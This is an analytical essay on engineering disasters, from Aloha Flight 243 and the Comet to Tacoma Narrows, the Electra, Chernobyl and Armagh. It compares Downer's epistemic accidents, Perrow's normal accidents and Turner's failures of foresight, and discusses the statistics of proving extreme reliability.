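Aloha itself reported the first case of cracking, in 1984. It also found a 7.5-inch crack on another of its 737s, along the same seam that later failed on Flight 243. A foreign airline reported several more cases in April 1987, and Boeing responded by alerting operators and asking them to inspect all the glued seams. The FAA then required inspection of only two seams, neither of which was the one that failed. An FAA official later explained that those two had seemed most likely to crack, and that the agency had considered how much work a wider order would involve.

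The airline's inspections were poor even by the standards of this narrower order. After the accident, investigators found cracks on one of the two seams that Aloha had to inspect. The required electrical test should have revealed them months earlier. The inspectors' records showed only two hours of formal training in such tests, and one inspector could not say what signs of corrosion he should look for. Aloha gave its aircraft a thorough check every 15,000 flying hours, more often than the 20,000 Boeing recommended, but its flights were so short that its aircraft made about one and a half times as many of them between checks as Boeing had planned for. The airline also divided each thorough check into 52 separate jobs, so nobody examined the whole aircraft at once.

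After the accident, investigators saw bulging skin and popped rivets on almost every 737 in Aloha's fleet. Boeing had inspected the fleet in late 1987 and told Aloha that the planes had deteriorated, but did not tell the FAA. A passenger noticed a crack in the skin as she boarded the accident flight but did not tell the crew.

Some of those involved thought the NTSB had put too much of the blame on Aloha. The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reported that one NTSB member dissented because he wanted the whole airline system to share responsibility for being slow to deal with ageing aircraft. The airline said it had complied with every FAA requirement. Downer thinks it significant that few if any sanctions followed, and points out that maintenance always looks messier on close inspection than in the manual.

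His strongest evidence is Boeing's belief about the tear straps. Boeing knew that the joints could crack, but it expected any serious tear to open a flap that everyone would notice. The FAA lists this among the assumptions that proved flawed, and says that several tests and the fleet's history had seemed to confirm it. Because Boeing thought damage to the fuselage skin would be obvious, it left the skin out of a special inspection programme for its older aircraft, which removed one of the checks that might have shown the belief was false.

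But by 1988 the belief was no longer as well founded as Downer suggests. In 1981 corrosion in the lower fuselage had caused another 737 to decompress explosively and break up over Taiwan. In 1985 fatigue cracks at a bad repair defeated the fail-safe design of a Japan Airlines 747, and 520 people died. Neither accident involved glued seams, but both showed that hidden damage could turn a tear into a catastrophe. Downer also writes that the 737 performed as predicted in each of Boeing's tests, including those on an old airframe. But according to the NTSB, Boeing's continuing fatigue tests on a rear fuselage section revealed cracks at multiple sites in October 1987, six months before the accident.

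Boeing could also have tested the design more fairly. It had known since the early 1970s that some joints were badly glued, so it had reason to build a section with bad joints and pressurise it until it failed. Researchers later tested panels with unglued joints and with cracks already cut along the rivet line. Downer's reading therefore works well for the engineers who designed the 737 in the 1960s, but much less well for those who were looking after it in 1987.

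Downer anticipates this kind of objection. He says he uses Aloha to illustrate his argument, not to prove it, and that the argument would hold without it. If some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the most careful engineers hold some false beliefs, then epistemic accidents must exist. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that any particular accident was unavoidable. A publisher can be sure that a thousand-page book will contain misprints, even though a proofreader could have caught any one of them. Downer admits that it will be very hard to tell which accidents are epistemic, because they all look predictable in hindsight. That makes the category hard to use in a dispute about blame, since almost anyone could claim that their accident belongs in it.

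### Epistemic accidents and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued, for a different reason, that some accidents are unavoidable. His argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) was about small faults that combine. His chief example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to Downer's summary, moisture leaking from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cold water to the cooling system. The backup valves were closed, but the operators could not see the light indicating this because a tag hanging from a switch covered it. Then a relief valve stuck, and its indicator light was misleading.

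Each of these faults was of a kind that happens every week in a large plant. Engineers can't remove all such faults or examine every combination of them. A plant with a thousand parts, each of which can fail in one way, has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million sets of three. Nearly all of these are harmless or very improbable, but there are so many that one of the improbable ones may well happen.

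Perrow thought the danger was greatest in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that people don't expect or can't see. In a tightly coupled one, trouble spreads quickly and automatically, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since the collapse of its sociology department would not bring down the physics department. An assembly line is tightly coupled but not complex, since one broken machine stops the line but everyone can see why. Perrow rated nuclear plants and large aircraft high on both.

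In Perrow's terms, Aloha 243 was a component failure accident rather than a normal accident, because one large component failed from a known cause, metal fatigue. Perrow thought that good engineering and management could prevent such accidents, but Downer disagrees about some of them.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Why nobody predicts it | Small faults can combine in too many ways | The false belief looks as sound as the true ones |
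| Where it is likeliest | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Whether it will happen again | Hardly ever in the same form | Probably, to similar machines |
| What engineers learn | Very little | That one of their theories or assumptions was wrong |

Downer uses Aloha as an example of the danger of novelty, even though aircraft makers had been using aluminium for decades, because he thinks experience can reveal new properties even in a familiar material. The glued joint is a better example of that danger than the metal, because the adhesive Boeing relied on to carry the load was hard to apply properly, and Boeing abandoned it within a few years.

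Epistemic accidents are instructive because they are likely to recur. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months in 1954. The first fell into the sea, and investigators could not find the cause in time to prevent the second breakup. Downer argues that if Flight 243 had vanished over the ocean, other old 737s would have failed in the same way. Instead, the FAA ordered inspections and repairs to the joints, made corrosion-control programmes compulsory, and eventually required manufacturers to show by full-scale tests that widespread fatigue would not occur within an aircraft's intended life.

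Downer wrote in 2010 that there had never been another incident like it. However, the NTSB has investigated another fuselage that ruptured at a lap joint, though there the skin stayed attached along its lower edge. The fracture along the upper edge ran through the lower row of rivets. In 1989, before this danger had appeared, the NTSB had used its findings from the first accident to warn that once airlines had repaired the upper row, the lower row would eventually become prone to cracks that nobody could see from outside.

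The claim that engineers learn almost nothing from a normal accident is harder to accept. Engineers learned little from Three Mile Island about why valves stick, which is the kind of lesson Downer has in mind. But plants can stop staff from hanging tags over warning lights, and they can install indicators that show a valve's actual position. These lessons about layout and working practice are also safety knowledge, and they help with many combinations of faults besides the one that occurred.

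### How long it takes to prove that something is safe

Downer's argument is strongest when engineers must show that failures are extremely rare. The FAA expects each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for an average of more than a billion flight hours before it fails.

If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it will run for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have given the system less than a 5 per cent chance of running that long. The limit is where e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

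To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, then, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate them. If the system failed once during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, or nearly 1,600 years. Downer quotes the computer scientist John Rushby's figure of 114,000 years, which is how long one system would take to run for a billion hours. A billion hours would not be enough, because a system that failed once per billion hours on average would have a 37 per cent chance of running that long without a failure.

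Two papers from 1993 supported this view for software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not establish failure rates as low as those demanded of life-critical programs. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in Britain, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how well a program's failure-free record predicts its future reliability. If engineers begin with no opinion about the failure rate and then watch a program run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so it has an even chance of lasting another t hours. After 10,000 hours without failing, it has only one chance in eleven of lasting another 100,000.

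Engineers try to get round the problem by duplicating parts. If each of two engines has one chance in 10,000 of failing on a given flight, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in 100 million. Testers only have to demonstrate the first figure and can calculate the second from it. But a flock of birds can hit both engines, and an exploding engine can damage its neighbour. If one engine failure in a hundred has a cause that also stops the other engine, the chance of losing both rises a hundredfold, to about one in a million. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty about software written by separate teams. The teams may make the same mistakes, and checking that they haven't would take about as long as testing the whole system.

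This arithmetic also holds only if the test resembles real use. Boeing could have pressurised its well-glued fuselage section for far longer without learning much about a badly glued one in Hawaii.

### Why airliners are reliable anyway

By this reasoning, nobody should be able to certify an airliner, or perhaps even build a reliable one. Yet Downer cites an estimate that a person who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash. He calls this the aviation paradox.

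His explanation is that regulators say they rely on tests and calculations, but in practice they look at how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfy themselves that the changes in the new one will do no harm, and assume that it will be about as reliable. This works because manufacturers have been refining the same basic design for almost seventy years. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised large savings in weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited until air forces had used them for decades before adopting them.

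The industry also has a great deal of experience to draw on. Airlines buy thousands of nearly identical aircraft and fly some of them for 20 hours a day, so even very rare faults eventually show up. Investigators sometimes search the ocean floor for years to explain one. Because designs change slowly, a lesson about one arrangement of rivets is still useful on the next model. Downer calls this habit of studying faults and making small corrections "recursive practice", a term he takes from the historian Edward Constant.

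Even this record is too short to show on its own that a system meets the official target. Downer says that 737s made about 232 million flights between 1976 and 2003. If those flights averaged two hours, a perfect record would show only that a given system failed less than once in about 155 million hours. To get nearer to a billion hours, regulators have to combine the records of different models, which means judging that the models are alike in the ways that matter. This raises the problem of relevance again, though in a milder form, because they are comparing one real aircraft with another.

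In Downer's account, the civil industry also learned about new materials partly from earlier crashes of military aircraft, which are far less reliable than airliners. He describes military aircraft as almost an unofficial test programme for airliners.

Downer thinks Concorde, though an exception among airliners, supports his point. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, and it needed a new shape of wing, special alloys and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. It had one fatal accident in 27 years, near Paris in 2000, but the whole fleet made only about 50,000 flights. One crash is not much evidence. But the estimate of 19,000 years implies a risk of death of about one in ten million per flight, and at that rate 50,000 flights would have had only about one chance in 200 of producing such a crash. Concorde was very probably less safe than ordinary airliners,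 but it is less certain that novelty was to blame. Downer mentions that pairing engines in a single housing contributed to the disaster and that regulations forbade this on other airliners, so part of the danger was already well known.

Nuclear engineers can't copy the method, because they have too few reactors. There were about 400 worldwide in 2011. If all of them had run for 60 years without an accident, that would be 24,000 reactor-years, and the rule of three would put the accident rate below one in 8,000 reactor-years. That limit is much higher than one failure per billion hours, or one in about 114,000 reactor-years. The actual record is worse, and Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown per 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years.

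Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. Some use pressurised water for cooling, some boiling water and others gas, and builders adapt each plant to the earthquakes and floods expected at its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly said that those designs had little bearing on the safety of other plants. They may be right, but Downer observes that one plant's years without an accident would then also be weak evidence that another is safe. Nuclear engineers do learn from experience. After Fukushima, they are unlikely to put all of a plant's backup generators underground again. But they have fewer chances to discover the small, specific faults that aviation engineers have spent decades removing, so they depend more on tests and models.

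### Finding dangers without measuring them

Some engineers and historians think this view holds engineering knowledge to too high a standard. Walter Vincenti described engineering as a practical discipline, concerned more with usefulness than with strict truth. Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time", whatever philosophers may say about tests. Downer agrees that this is a fair answer for most technology, but thinks it fails for reactors and airliners because a claim of one failure in a billion hours is a claim of near certainty, which even small doubts about a test can undermine.

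Engineers can make a failure less likely without knowing how often it will happen. A crack in one test section is enough to reveal a danger, even though no number of clean tests can prove that there is none. In 1972 Boeing had no reliable failure rate for its glued joints, but it could see that they corroded, and it replaced them with thicker ones. Boeing also understood how the joint carried its load, which let it warn of fatigue cracks in 1974, ten years before anyone reported one in service. If the airlines and the FAA had acted fully on that warning, Flight 243 might well have reached Honolulu without losing its roof.

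Engineers can also design on the assumption that some of their beliefs are wrong. In 1978 the FAA began to require damage tolerance, under which designers of new aircraft must analyse how cracks will grow and show that the structure can withstand them. This protects against cracks from causes that nobody has thought of, including bad glue, as long as inspectors can find them in time. It doesn't protect against everything. The tear straps, an earlier attempt at the same thing, failed because the designers had imagined one long crack, not hundreds of short ones.

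Engineers can't know from this kind of analysis when to stop looking for faults. A team that has removed forty faults doesn't know whether two or two hundred remain, and if even one failure would be intolerable, that number matters most. Downer's advice for reactors is to stop treating the probability of a meltdown as known and to plan for one. In 1957 American officials studied the consequences of a major accident, but they largely gave up such work after a 1975 study put the probability extremely low. When Fukushima failed in 2011, the US regulator's models of fallout went no further than 50 miles from the plant.

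## The view that the knowledge came first and accidents forced its use

Boeing warned airlines about fatigue cracks in its glued joints fourteen years before Flight 243 lost its roof. Barry Turner thought that disasters usually have a similar history. Somebody knows about the danger, or several people each know part of it, but nobody puts the parts together, or the people in charge don't believe the danger is real, or the remedy costs more than anyone wants to pay. The accident then draws attention to the problem and creates the political will to fix it. If Turner is right, engineers could often have learned the same lesson from what people already knew, before anyone died.

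### Failures of foresight

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared the public inquiries into three disasters. One was Aberfan, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in Wales in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Waste heaps in the Welsh valleys had slid before. A coal company had written a memorandum in 1939 on how to prevent such slides, and a local engineer had complained in 1963 about the danger to the school. But the National Coal Board, which owned the heap, thought of safety as a concern for miners underground and had no policy for managing heaps.

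Turner called such cases failures of foresight. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, describes the stages of his model. People start with accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and precautions that fit them. During an "incubation period", often of several years, events that contradict these beliefs accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. Then another event exposes them all at once. After the disaster and the rescue, an inquiry revises the accepted beliefs, and the process can begin again.

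Turner gave several reasons why people miss the warning signs. They may hold rigid beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or concentrate on a lesser problem that hides the greater one. The information may be spread among people who don't talk to each other. The safety rules may be out of date, so nobody takes breaches seriously. People are also reluctant to fear the worst. He added that powerful organisations can decide what counts as a hazard.

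Turner was more interested in warnings that nobody recognised as warnings than in managers who gamble on a known danger, as they do in the popular version of this argument. If someone had recognised the danger but responded badly, he was inclined to call the result an accident and to reserve "disaster" for cases with a long incubation. The difference matters for prevention because a regulator can punish people for gambling on a danger but not for failing to see one.

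Even the accidents people most often cite in his favour differ a good deal in how much the designers knew beforehand and how much a test could have shown them.

### Metal fatigue

On 8 May 1842 a crowded train was returning to Paris from a royal festival at Versailles when an axle broke on its leading engine. The carriages ran into the wreck and caught fire. Railway staff had locked the compartment doors, as was then the custom, and more than 50 people died.

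The idea that repeated loading can break metal was in print before the fire at Versailles. According to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, the German mining official Wilhelm Albert published the first article on fatigue in 1837, after testing the iron chains that hoisted loads out of mines. Railway engineers had not applied his finding to axles, and the fire gave them a strong reason to investigate why axles broke.

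William Rankine's paper on axles came the next year. His advice to avoid abrupt changes of diameter was sound, but he had little theory to support it. Most engineers believed that use slowly turned the fibres in wrought iron into brittle crystals. Rankine objected that this was hard to prove, since the crystals might have been there when the axle was new. Petroski reports that the crystal theory nevertheless remained the standard view for the rest of the century. An engineer who believed it would look for better iron rather than reshape a sharp corner where a crack could grow.

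Ordinary breakages provided more evidence. In 1854 the engineer Frederick Braithwaite described a cast-iron girder that broke under a brewery vat after workers had filled and emptied the vat many times. He also described the cranks of a brewery pump, which broke repeatedly. He credited a colleague, Joshua Field, with suggesting the word "fatigue".

In the 1850s August Wöhler, an engineer on a Prussian railway, attached instruments to axles in service to record how far they bent. He then built machines that spun a loaded bar, so that each point on its surface stretched and shortened once in every turn, as it does in a railway axle. He counted the turns until the bar broke, then repeated the test with a lighter load. Bars lasted longer under lighter loads, and below a certain stress iron bars seemed to last indefinitely. He also found that a bar's life depended more on the range over which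 the stress varied than on its highest value. The accident at Versailles had drawn attention to the problem of broken axles, but engineers learned how to choose a safe stress for an axle from the experiments he had published by 1870.

Engineers had long known about metal fatigue when the British company de Havilland began designing the Comet, the first jet airliner, in 1946. Even the public knew about it from fiction. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that at the opening of the inquiry into the Comet crashes, counsel for the Crown cited Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, whose hero predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner.

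De Havilland's engineers were careful. The Comet flew at more than 35,000 feet, about twice the height of other airliners, and the pressure difference between its cabin and the outside air was about 50% greater than usual. British rules required a cabin to survive one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the court of inquiry's report, de Havilland tested its cabin sections to twice the working pressure. The company believed that a cabin that passed this test would not fail from fatigue in normal use, and the regulator and other experts agreed.

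By the middle of 1952, de Havilland was having doubts about the Comet, which had been carrying passengers since May. Wings on other aircraft had cracked earlier than expected, and British officials had begun to draft rules that would require makers to pressurise a cabin thousands of times. In July 1953 de Havilland took the front section of cabin from its earlier tests and began applying the working pressure repeatedly. The skin cracked at the corner of a window in September, after about 18,000 applications in all. The result looked reassuring, because the company expected each Comet to make 10,000 flights and none had yet made many more than 800.

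On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, and all 35 people aboard died. The airline grounded its fleet while de Havilland made modifications to cover every cause anyone could imagine. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* lists the causes they covered, which ranged from engine fires to wing fatigue but did not include cabin fatigue. The Comets returned to service on 23 March. On 8 April another broke up near Naples after about 900 pressurised flights, killing 21.

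Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a complete Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst after 3,057 cycles, including those from flights the plane had already made. The crack began at the corner of an escape hatch window. De Havilland had calculated an average stress near the corners of 28,000 pounds per square inch. The investigators found that the stress at the edge was probably more than 40,000, in a metal that broke at about 65,000.

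De Havilland's test section had lasted six times as long because the company had earlier overpressurised it, which unintentionally strengthened the window corners, where it would later fail. At twice the working pressure, the metal at the corners stretched permanently, while the skin around it stretched only elastically. When the pressure was released, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. The working pressure then had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull on the corners, so the peak stress in each cycle was lower than in a normal Comet.

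The company's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, told the inquiry that he had known the overpressure might lengthen the section's life, but had thought the margin large enough to cover this. The court judged his view reasonable "in the then state of knowledge". The verdict was generous but perhaps fair, since nobody then knew how large the effect could be. The test had also shown only how long one cabin lasted, and nominally identical cabins can have very different lives.

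The Comet only partly fits Turner's account. Its designers knew about fatigue and eventually tested for it, but they underestimated how severe it was in a pressure cabin. Walker (1956), in *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue*, wrote that tests on the complete aircraft had suggested that cabin fatigue was more critical than generally supposed. This was new knowledge, but it did not have to come from a crash. De Havilland had applied 16,000 cycles between July and September 1953. At that rate, a cabin section with no previous strength tests would have cracked in about two weeks if its life had been like that of the aircraft tested in the tank. That would have been months before the accident at Elba. In 1956 British regulators began requiring makers to use cabins with no previous strength tests for fatigue testing.

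The US Air Force was slower to learn this lesson. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, report that it accepted the Boeing B-47 bomber after tests with steady loads only. Four B-47s crashed because of fatigue between 13 March and 10 April 1958, two of them on the same day. Two of the four had flown for less than 1,300 hours. The bomber was in production before the Comets crashed, but the air force had three years after the British inquiry to begin fatigue tests on a complete aircraft. After the B-47 crashes, it inspected and repaired more than 1,600 bombers and set up a programme for monitoring aircraft structures that still exists. The B-47 case fits Turner's account much better than the Comet case does.

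### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and shook apart on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Wind had destroyed or badly damaged at least ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889. In 1854, wind brought down the bridge over the Ohio at Wheeling, then the longest in the world, and a newspaper described the deck twisting and heaving before it fell. Designers in the 1930s nevertheless dropped Roebling's precautions against the wind.

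They had a theory that seemed to justify this. A suspension bridge has a stiffening girder along its deck to stop a heavy load from bending the roadway too sharply. Older calculations assumed that the cable kept its shape when traffic came onto the bridge. The deflection theory, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan published in 1888, allowed for the fact that the cable sinks a little and that a tight cable resists being pulled out of shape. It gives the bending moment in the girder as

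M = M₀ − hy − (H + h)v

Here M₀ is the moment the traffic would cause in a simple beam, H is the horizontal pull in the cables from the bridge's own weight, h is the extra pull from the traffic, y is the depth of the cable below a straight line between the tower tops, and v is the distance the deck sinks. The older theory lacked the last term. At Tacoma H was about 24 million pounds, so each foot the deck sank reduced the moment in the girder by at least 24 million foot-pounds. The cables reduce the moment more in heavier and longer bridges, so the girder can be thinner.

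Leon Moisseiff, a New York engineer, used the theory on the Manhattan Bridge and later extended it to steady wind against the side of a bridge. The state's engineer at Tacoma, Clark Eldridge, had planned a bridge with trusses 25 feet deep, at a cost of $11 million. Moisseiff proposed solid girders only 8 feet deep, which saved several million dollars. The span was 2,800 feet, so the girders' depth was 1/350 of the span, about half the proportion on the Golden Gate Bridge. The deck was also unusually narrow for its length.

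Moisseiff's theory was correct for traffic and steady wind, but it had no term for a wind force that changes as the deck moves, and that force destroyed the bridge. The deck had risen and fallen in quite light winds for four months. On the last morning, a fitting that held one of the cables slipped at midspan, and the deck began to twist from side to side. When it tilted, the air flowing past pushed it further in the direction it was already turning, so each twist took energy from the wind and made the next one larger. Engineers call this flutter. Unlike ordinary resonance, it does not require gusts that match the bridge's rhythm.

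Aircraft designers had dealt with wing flutter since the First World War, and the American engineer Theodore Theodorsen had published a mathematical theory of it in 1935, but few bridge engineers read aeronautics. Julie Mark Cohen, who described the fractured galvanised rods, thinks such gaps are common. In *Unrecognized Knowledge*, published in STRUCTURE, she lists eight areas in which structural engineers did not use relevant knowledge, much of it from neighbouring fields, and failures followed.

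Engineers also had more recent signs of trouble. New York's Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, which had similar shallow girders, moved noticeably in the wind after it opened in 1939. Theodore Condron, who reviewed the Tacoma design for the federal agency lending the money, thought the deck was too narrow and recommended widening it, but he deferred to Moisseiff because of his reputation. Condron was worried about wind pushing the bridge sideways, however, so he had not predicted what happened. At the University of Washington, F. B. Farquharson had been testing models of the bridge because of its movements. He had suggested either cutting holes in the girders or adding curved plates to smooth the flow of air, and the authorities were preparing to do the work when the bridge fell a few days later.

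The three engineers who investigated for the federal government, among them the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, found that Moisseiff had followed accepted practice and did not blame him. The profession had known that wind wrecked light, short bridges but had not realised that the same forces could threaten such a large one. That seems right but incomplete. The old accidents showed that wind could destroy a flexible deck, but nobody had explained how, and without an explanation engineers could not tell when a bridge was heavy enough to be safe.

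The collapse made engineers take an old danger seriously again, and Petroski says it did much to win recognition for case histories as a source of judgement in design. It also started research that produced new knowledge. Farquharson and others spent years testing models in wind tunnels, and in 1971 Robert Scanlan and John Tomko published measurements of the forces that moving decks of different shapes produce. Bridge designers now routinely test long decks in wind tunnels. Farquharson's models show that they had the means to do so in 1938, but they had no reason to test a bridge as they would a wing.

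### Propeller whirl flutter

With aircraft propellers, engineers had a fuller account of the danger before it killed anyone. In 1938 E. S. Taylor and K. A. Browne published a paper about mounting aircraft engines on soft supports to reduce the vibration reaching the cabin. While working out the mathematics, they found that a propeller on such a mount could become unstable.

A spinning propeller is a gyroscope, so if something pushes its shaft upwards, the shaft also swings sideways. On a springy mount, a gust can therefore start the shaft tracing out a small cone. The tilted blades meet the air unevenly, and the resulting forces can push the shaft further along its circular path. A stiff mount with enough damping stops the wobble within a few turns. If the mount is too soft for the aircraft's speed, the wobble grows, which is called whirl flutter.

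For twenty years whirl flutter was a curiosity, because the piston-engined aircraft of the time had engine mounts much stiffer than they needed to avoid it. The Lockheed Electra, a four-engined turboprop airliner, entered service in January 1959. On 29 September of that year an Electra lost a wing over Texas, killing all 34 people aboard. Investigators could not explain the crash. On 17 March 1960 another Electra lost a wing over Indiana, killing 63.

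The FAA ordered pilots to fly the remaining Electras more slowly, and Lockheed and NASA began testing models in a wind tunnel. A model was stable with sound engine mounts, but with weakened mounts the propeller and engine began to whirl. As the whirling grew, it slowed until it nearly matched the rate at which the wing naturally bent up and down. The wing then shook violently enough to break. The most likely explanation of the crashes was that something had already damaged an engine mount on each aircraft, though investigators never established exactly what. Lockheed strengthened the mounts and the wings, and later US rules required designers to show that an aircraft would stay free of flutter even with part of an engine mount broken.

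The Electra's designers were right that an undamaged aircraft had a safe margin, but they had not considered what would happen if a mount broke. The 1938 paper did not raise the question because it was about comfort and was written without knowledge of how a whirling engine would affect the wing of a later aircraft. But the equations already showed that softer mounts reduced the safety margin, and damage makes a mount softer. Testing a weakened mount in a wind tunnel would have cost Lockheed very little compared with rebuilding its fleet. Of the accidents discussed here, this is perhaps the one that an engineer reading the existing literature could have done the most to prevent.

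### Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, the reactor's own designers were among those who knew about the danger. The plant, in Soviet Ukraine, had RBMK reactors, which operators controlled by lowering rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. When a rod was fully out, a length of graphite attached below it sat in the middle of the core, with about 1.25 metres of water beneath. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. So lowering a rod from the very top to stop the reaction could instead speed it up in the bottom of the core for the first few seconds.

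The effect was usually tiny, but it grew if nearly all the rods were fully out and most of the power came from the bottom of the core. Both conditions roughly held on the night of 26 April 1986, when the operators of Unit 4 were running a delayed safety test at very low power. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods started down, and the reactor was destroyed within seconds.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised review usually known as INSAG-7, reports that engineers had measured the effect in late 1983, during the start-up of the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and of Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. The reactor's scientific manager pointed out how dangerous it could be and wrote, "It seems likely that a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". The chief designer told the other plants about the effect and said that he would change the rods, but he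 didn't, and no one adopted the limits he proposed on how many rods operators could withdraw. According to the IAEA, people widely believed that the effect would matter only under conditions that would never arise.

Some of the remedies were even older. A 1965 draft design had rods long enough to cover the whole height of the core, but the designers shortened them in later versions. In 1977 the chief designer proposed inserting extra absorbers into the bottom of the core during an emergency shutdown, but most plants, including Chernobyl Unit 4, never made the change. Two earlier accidents with RBMK reactors, at Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl in 1982, had also exposed weaknesses in the design, but Chernobyl's staff never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident.

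The first international review missed nearly all of this. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that operators had caused the accident by breaking rules, and did not mention the rods. Western analysts who tried to simulate the accident had difficulty matching the power surge that the Soviet scientists had described. They looked for something that could have added to the surge and worked out that the rods might be responsible. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. The IAEA's advisers later wrote that some of the supposed violations had not been violations, though they still faulted the operators for changing the test as they went along.

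It isn't certain that the rods set off the final surge. The IAEA calls them "probably a decisive contributory factor" and says that pump trouble or a burst fuel channel could have caused an almost identical accident. *Sensitivity Study of the Positive Scram Effect Relevant to the Chernobyl Accident*, a later analysis with a French computer model, supports the view that the rods mattered during the first seconds. The uncertainty makes little difference to Turner's argument, because a known fault in the emergency shutdown system went uncorrected for more than two years before the explosion, and engineers corrected it soon after. They changed the rods, added fixed absorbers to the core, and developed a fast shutdown system that took 2.5 seconds instead of 18.

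The accident did add some knowledge. Until shortly before 1986, Soviet engineers had no computer models good enough to show how an RBMK would behave in an emergency. Calculations after the accident showed that with the equivalent of only seven rods left in the core, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. The designers do not seem to have known this, but they knew enough to forbid the conditions that led to it.

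### Armagh

An 1889 railway accident near Armagh, in what is now Northern Ireland, taught engineers almost nothing. On 12 June, a Sunday-school excursion train stalled on a hill, and the crew decided to take the front half over the top and come back for the rest. The train's vacuum brake worked only while the carriages were connected to the engine, so when the crew uncoupled the rear ten vehicles, only a hand brake and some stones under the wheels held them. The front half rolled back slightly and nudged the rear vehicles, which ran down the hill into the next train. About 80 people died, many of them children.

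Railway engineers had solved the problems behind the Armagh collision years before it happened. George Westinghouse developed an automatic brake in 1872. It uses air pressure to hold the brakes off, so if a train divides and the pressure escapes, every carriage brakes by itself. Signalmen on many lines already used the block system, which keeps a train out of a stretch of track until the one in front has left it, but the railway at Armagh sent trains out at timed intervals. Government inspectors had been urging companies to adopt both since the 1870s, and many companies had put it off because of the cost.

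Eleven weeks after the accident, Parliament passed an act that let the government compel every passenger railway to use automatic brakes and the block system. Railway engineers did not need to discover a mechanism or test anything. The accident had only the effect that Turner's account would lead one to expect, and a determined government could have brought in the same law in 1880.

| Accident | Already on record | Why people had not acted on it | What the accident added |
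|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1842 | repeated loads break iron chains | nobody had applied it to axles | attention, then research |
| Armagh, 1889 | automatic brakes and block signalling | cost | compulsion |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | wind had wrecked lighter bridges | engineers thought large bridges immune | renewed caution, then a theory of flutter in bridges |
| Comets, 1954 | fatigue in axles and wings | a misleading test | how severe fatigue was in cabins, and a better test |
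| Electras, 1959–60 | the mathematics of whirl flutter | sound mounts gave a safe margin | the effect of a damaged mount, and a new rule |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | the control-rod effect | people thought the conditions would never arise | the size of the effect, and new rods |

### How clear were the warnings?

After an accident, people can easily find the document that predicted it but struggle to imagine how that document looked beforehand. In a 1995 experiment, the American researchers Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to read evidence and judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter thought it should. Other people read the same evidence but also learned that a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of them held the city negligent for not having paid. Telling them to guard against hindsight made almost no difference.

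This supports Downer's objection that warnings stand out only afterwards. But Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight, so the objection applies more to people who use his work to assign blame than to Turner.

In February 1984 the institute that designed the Chernobyl reactor sent out a letter about the effect, with the head of the plant on the mailing list. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published an amateur translation. The letter is chilling to someone who knows what happened, but it may have looked routine to a busy plant manager. It gave the size of the effect as at most 0.03β, or 3 per cent of β, which is roughly the amount of extra reactivity at which a chain reaction runs out of control. It also said that the effect had never appeared when all the rods went in together, because some of them were always partly lowered already, and it called the effect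 "a known phenomenon" on which decisions had been made.

The designers are harder to excuse than the manager. They understood why the partly lowered rods masked the effect, so they could have seen that it might appear if almost none were partly lowered. They also had easy remedies, such as limiting the number of fully withdrawn rods, which would have required only new instructions to operators, although the limit proposed in the letter was too loose to guarantee safety. Hindsight may exaggerate how obvious the danger was, but the designers had themselves promised to correct the rods.

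The cost of acting on a warning has to include the cost of acting on all the others that looked equally serious. Suppose an organisation receives 200 plausible warnings a year, and only one warning in ten years foretells a disaster. To be sure of catching it, the organisation has to act on all 2,000. At £20,000 each, that comes to £40 million, which is well worth spending on a reactor but far too much for a footbridge. Turner's account is therefore more useful where a failure would be very costly, because it then makes sense to follow up warnings even if most prove false.

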